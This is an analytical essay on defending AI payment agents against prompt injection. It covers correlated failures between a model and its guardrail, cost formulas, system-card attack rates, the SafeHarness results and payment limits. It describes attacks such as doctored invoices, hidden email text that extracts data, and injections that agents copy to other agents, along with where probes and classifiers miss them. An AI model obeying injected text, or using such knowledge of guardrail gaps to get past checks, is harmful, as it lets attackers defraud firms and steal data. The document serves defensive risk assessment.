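When the model and the guardrail each fail on 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both if the failures are uncorrelated. A correlation of one-third raises this share to 4%. The guardrail then misses 40% of the attacks that fool the model, four times its overall miss rate.

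An attack that works on the model may be more likely than others to get past the guardrail too. An invoice that gives a false account number in ordinary business language contains no suspicious command for either to detect. A guardrail built on the same language model as the agent may misread the same text. An attacker who can test attacks on both will keep only the ones that get past both.

Anthropic uses two layers of protection, together called auto mode, in some of its products. Prompt injection probes scan tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier checks the tool calls the model proposes. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. Checking at two points makes shared failures less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the failures are statistically independent.

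### A worked example

Suppose the payment agent now receives 100 doctored invoices a year, each designed to divert €4,200. The attack success rate (ASR) is 10% for model A and 2.4% for model B.

| Set-up | Successful attacks per year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10.0 | €42,000 |
| A, with a guardrail that misses 40% of the attacks that fool it | 4.0 | €16,800 |
| B alone | 2.4 | €10,080 |
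| A, with a guardrail that misses 10% of the attacks that fool it | 1.0 | €4,200 |

The guardrail makes A safer than an unprotected B only if it misses less than 24% (2.4 / 10) of the attacks that succeed against A. The firm can't tell from a vendor's overall miss rate of 10% whether the guardrail meets that threshold.

The guardrail also has costs. If H is the number of harmless invoices, f the false positive rate, c the cost of each false alarm and K the yearly cost of running the guardrail, it pays for itself when

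N × a × (1 − m) × D > H × f × c + K

Suppose a company receives 9,900 harmless invoices a year, the guardrail flags 1% of them, each false alarm takes €10 of a clerk's time, and the guardrail costs €3,000 a year to run. The total cost is €3,990 a year. If the guardrail misses 40% of the attacks that fool the model, it saves €25,200 a year with A but only €6,048 with B. It is worth having with either model, but with B the net gain is only €2,058. With B, the guardrail would cost more than it saved if it missed more than 60% of the attacks that fool the model, or if it flagged more than 3.1% of harmless invoices. The same would be true with a model whose ASR was below about 1.6%.

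Lost tasks can also determine whether a guardrail is worth deploying. If the agent abandons every flagged invoice and a clerk has to process each one by hand for €50, the guardrail costs €7,950 a year, more than it saves with B.

The best alarm threshold also depends on the model. Suppose a more sensitive setting would cut the guardrail's miss rate on the attacks that matter from 40% to 20% but raise its false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The extra false alarms would cost the firm €3,960 a year. The firm should choose the more sensitive setting with A, where it would avoid another €8,400 in losses, but not with B, where it would avoid only €2,016.

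### Testing the model and guardrail together

To find m, the firm has to run each candidate model with and without each guardrail, on the same attacks and the same harmless invoices. With two models and two guardrails, there are eight set-ups, because each model runs with neither guardrail, with each one alone, and with both.

If a guardrail only blocks things, the firm can save money by running the model alone, recording the successful attacks, and checking which ones the guardrail blocks. A guardrail that sends feedback to the agent or passes the request to another model changes what happens next, so the firm has to run it live with the model.

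A good model makes m harder to measure, because it produces few successful attacks for the guardrail to catch. Out of 1,000 attacks on B, about 24 would succeed. If the guardrail missed ten of those, m would be 42%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 61%. That interval just includes 60%, the value of m at which the guardrail is no longer worth deploying. The firm could add attacks known to work on B, but it would have to exclude them from its estimate of B's ASR.

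### What the system cards report

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains unusually complete results of this kind. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without the guardrail and then with it. All models had reasoning turned on.

| Model | Coding, with probes | Computer use, with probes | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.28% → 0% |
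| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.64% → 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% → 34.09% | 2.50% → 1.93% | 6.04% → 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.09% → 0% |

Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, attacked the coding and computer-use agents, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The coding column shows results for a newer version of Shade that trained for longer, on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this version as a stress test, so the rates are far higher than a firm should expect in practice. Against the older version, Opus 5's rate was 2.68% without probes and 0.39% with them.

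In the coding test, Sonnet 5 was by far the least vulnerable model without probes, but Fable 5.1 was the least vulnerable with them. Opus 5 was almost five times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 without probes, but only slightly more vulnerable with them. A developer who compared the models without probes and added probes later would probably have picked Sonnet 5 and ended up with a somewhat more vulnerable agent than one using Fable 5.1.

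The same results suggest that many of the attempts that fooled Sonnet 5 also got past the probes. With probes, Opus 5's rate fell to 20% of its original level, while Sonnet 5's fell only to 81%. Since 91% of all attempts fooled Opus 5, the 20% should be close to the probes' miss rate across all attempts. If the probes had also missed only 20% of the attempts that fooled Sonnet 5, its rate would have fallen to about 4%, not 15.76%. These figures are approximations, because the runs with and without probes were separate and the attacker may not have sent every model the same texts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

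Probes did less to stop a persistent attacker. Within 200 attempts, the newer attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 coding scenarios on Opus 5, with or without probes. On Fable 5.1, probes reduced the count only from 38 to 36. A guardrail that stops four attempts in five is therefore much more useful if the firm acts on the first alarm, for example by holding all further email from that sender. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they target.

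In the computer-use test, the probes made no measurable difference to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, too few for the test to show much of an effect. The large reduction in the coding test may not carry over to computer-use agents.

In the browser test, auto mode stopped every attack on three of the four models. The test had 110 environments with ten attempts in each. If attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together, the sample is closer to 110 independent cases than 1,100, and the 95% upper limit on the true attack success rate is about 2.7%. The attacks were also developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is weak evidence of how well auto mode would stop an attacker who developed attacks against it.

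Some published results describe a model together with its safeguards. The Decoder reported that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5, but that result applied to Anthropic's own software. In the newer browser test, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards. A developer who runs the model in a different harness should plan for an attack success rate like 2.09% rather than zero.

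### When one guardrail weakens another defence

Fable 5.1's coding result also partly reflects the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a classifier for cybersecurity misuse flags a request, as it does for Fable 5. In the test with the newer attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and Anthropic reports that none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

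So a guardrail against misuse probably made the agent more vulnerable to prompt injection. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and the attacks it didn't flag may have been weaker. The effect also depends on the attacks. On Gray Swan's separate injection benchmark, 23% of runs went to the older model, and attacks succeeded about as often in those runs (0.06%) as in the ones Fable 5.1 handled (0.07%).

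The formula starts from a fixed ASR for the model, which a guardrail can only reduce. But a guardrail that switches requests to a different model can raise the ASR, which is another reason to test the whole combination of model and guardrails.

### What other companies publish

Comparable results from OpenAI and Google are harder to find. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives indirect injection scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, taken from a research blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. If these are the shares of attacks resisted, Luna failed about one and a half times as often as Sol. But a single score for each model doesn't show how much a guardrail would add, so a developer can't use it to calculate m.

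VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google after the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic had published prompt injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers. OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, which covered known attacks through connectors (links to outside services). Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. The comparison predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

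Outside tests fill only part of the gap. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their injection-specific guardrails. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may add protection. A developer therefore can't tell whether Gemini's rate reflects the model alone or the model with added protection.

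Anthropic published such results for its browser extension in a better format, charting each of four models on its own, with the old safeguards, and with the improved ones. Developers can see from such a chart whether an improvement came from the model, which they would get by using it, or from safeguards that they might have to build themselves.

### Interactions before an unsafe outcome

A residual failure rate can be hard to picture. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, also report its inverse, which they call NNH:

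NNH = 1 / unsafe behaviour rate

The unsafe behaviour rate is the share of runs in which the agent acts unsafely, excluding runs that failed before reaching a safety-relevant decision. If 2% of interactions are unsafe, the number needed to harm (NNH) is 50, meaning the firm should expect one unsafe outcome per 50 interactions on average.

SafeHarness is a set of guardrails built into the agent's harness. It filters incoming text, checks proposed actions, restricts tools, and restores an earlier state after an attack. Lin and colleagues tested it on 200 tasks, both without attacks and with five kinds of attack. The table shows results for the model DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode. The last column for each harness gives the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely.

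| Protection | Single agent: NNH | Single agent: safe and complete | Agent with critic: NNH | Agent with critic: safe and complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 45.6% | 2.22 | 48.1% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 2.46 | 55.7% | 3.14 | 62.3% |
| Imitation of LlamaFirewall | 2.14 | 49.5% | 2.52 | 54.0% |
| SafeHarness | 3.48 | 67.5% | 3.80 | 59.4% |

SafeHarness had the highest NNH in both harnesses. But when a second agent reviewed the first one's actions, plain safety instructions led to slightly more tasks that were both safe and complete than SafeHarness did. SafeHarness blocked more actions, and the share of all tasks that received a meaningful response fell from 86.5% without protection to 77.9% with SafeHarness. Written instructions cost almost nothing, so a developer should try them before buying other guardrails, and measure those guardrails against an agent that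 already has the instructions.

These NNH values are low because every task was chosen to be risky and most runs included an attack. An office agent would have a much higher NNH. If the payment agent processes 10,000 invoices a year and 2.4 attacks succeed, its NNH is about 4,200 invoices. Adding a guardrail that misses 40% of those attacks would raise the NNH to about 10,400. The study also used simulated tools and a language model to judge safety, so its results are better for comparing forms of protection than for forecasting incidents.

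With an NNH of 10,400, if incidents are independent, there is a 50% chance of at least one by about the 7,200th invoice and a 63% chance by the 10,400th. The NNH can make small gains look large. Cutting the unsafe rate from 2% to 1% raises the NNH from 50 to 100 and prevents 100 incidents per 10,000 interactions. Cutting it again to 0.5% raises the NNH to 200 but prevents only 50 more incidents.

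### When one success could be ruinous

Expected harm is an average, so two agents with the same expected harm can pose very different risks. Suppose one agent loses €4,200 about ten times a year, and another has a 2.1% chance each year of losing €2 million. Both have an expected loss of €42,000 a year. A firm with €500,000 in reserves can budget for the first agent's losses, but the second agent has about a 19% chance of bankrupting it within ten years.

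When the firm couldn't survive the loss from a successful attack, the important number is the chance that at least one attack succeeds. If attacks succeed independently, that chance is about 1 − e^(−N × a × m). In the worked example, if the guardrail misses only 10% of the attacks that fool model B, an average of 0.24 attacks still succeed each year, which means a 21% chance of at least one success each year.

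Testing can't realistically show that such a risk is low enough. To keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below 0.1% with 100 attacks a year, the combined failure rate has to be below one in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 300,000 independent attacks with no successes.

Successful attacks may also come in groups. A thief who finds one invoice that works can send it again the next day. Cross describes simulations in which OpenAI's testers found injections that made an agent copy the attack into its own emails, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read it. In such cases, the damage per success depends on how many agents read the first agent's output, and the firm's bad years are worse than a model that treats successes as independent would predict.

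### Limits on the damage

A firm can also cap D, the damage per successful attack. The cap still works even if every benchmark score used to estimate an attack's chance of success is wrong.

The firm could ask its bank to limit the payment agent to €5,000 per payment and €20,000 per day, and to allow payments only to accounts on file. The daily limit is necessary because an attacker could split a large payment into small ones. If someone compares the payments with the orders every Friday, the firm could lose at most €100,000 in a five-day week, whatever the model does. Checking every day would reduce the maximum loss to €20,000. Because of the €5,000 limit, a clerk would have to handle a legitimate invoice for €12,000 separately.

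Narrower permissions work similarly. Cross gives the example of a finance agent that can download raw datasets to summarise reports, so it can also download them for an attacker. If the agent can read only the finished reports, a successful injection exposes much less.

A limit is more reliable when the bank's system or the database enforces it, because a limit inside the agent's harness could fail if the harness is flawed. Cross also describes flaws in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a framework for building agents, that let injected text run unauthorised code because of how the framework connected the model's output to tools.

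Human approval limits damage only if the approver can see what is wrong. If an attacker has fooled the agent, a clerk who relies on the agent's summary of a payment can be fooled by the same invoice. The approval screen should take the account number directly from the payment system and show when it last changed. If the change was recent, the clerk could call the supplier on a phone number the firm already had. Approval also has to cover every action that can do serious harm. In the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as Cross recounts it, hidden text in an email could extract confidential data without the user clicking anything.

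Lin and colleagues built SafeHarness with several limits that other developers could copy. They sort tools into five levels of risk: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. The agent's permit for each tool expires after a set time or number of uses. After an attack, SafeHarness disables the destructive tools first, then network access, then the ability to run commands, and finally everything except reading. It restores these permissions step by step after a run of safe actions, such as five in a row.

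SafeHarness also saves the state of the environment at intervals and returns to the last saved state when it confirms an attack. That would undo a change to a supplier's account number, but not a sent email or a cleared payment, so sending emails and making payments still need their own limits. An attacker might also wait for the permissions to return, so a firm that handles payments may prefer to have a person restore them.

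General security guidance supports these limits. NIST's catalogue of security controls for computer systems includes the principle of least privilege, under which each user, and each process acting for a user, should have only the access its task requires. It also includes separation of duties, under which no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. Both principles base protection on what the agent could do, so they still apply when an agent has a good safety score.

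### Paying for a better model or for guardrails

After setting these limits, the firm can compare ways to spend its next euro. In the worked example, replacing A with B prevents 7.6 successful attacks a year, and adding a guardrail that misses 40% of the attacks that fool A prevents six. Each measure prevents fewer attacks once the other is in place. If the guardrail also misses 40% of the attacks that fool B, adding it after the switch to B prevents only 1.44 attacks a year, and switching to B after adding the guardrail prevents about three.

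The price of the model often matters less than developers expect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If processing an invoice takes 30,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, it costs $0.32, or $3,200 for 10,000 invoices. Even a free model would be the worse choice if it let through just one more €4,200 attack a year. A support agent that handles ten million messages of the same length a year would cost $3.2 million, and if a successful attack on it did little harm, a cheaper model with a guardrail could easily be better.

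Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads and is more resistant to prompt injection. A firm still using Opus 5 should probably test the upgrade before it buys another guardrail. But Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 5.5, when tested as an agent without additional safeguards, refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. This matters mainly for agents that take requests from the public.

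Choosing a better model is usually preferable to adding guardrails when attacks can arrive by many routes or do harm that is hard to describe in a rule, such as a misleading summary. The same is true when false alarms cause serious problems, or when the guardrail misses most of the attacks that fool the current model. In the coding test, probes stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that otherwise succeeded against Sonnet 5, so a developer using that model would have needed a different guardrail, or a different model with the same probes.

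Guardrails have the advantage when harm requires one of a few actions that ordinary code can check, as with payments to accounts on file. They also make sense when the firm can't change models, or changes them so often that it needs protection independent of any one model. A good guardrail can more than make up for a weaker model. In the browser test, Fable 5 with auto mode had a lower rate (0.09%) than Sonnet 5 without it (0.28%), although Fable 5 was far more vulnerable when neither had safeguards.

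If the firm isn't sure how many attacks it will meet, it can repeat the calculation for different numbers. In the worked example, the guardrail on B pays for itself at 100 attacks a year, and still would at 66. At the 50 attacks a year the firm met before, the guardrail would cost about €4,000 and prevent about €3,000 of losses. The firm would then do better using B without the guardrail, keeping the payment limits, and spending the money on checking payments more often.
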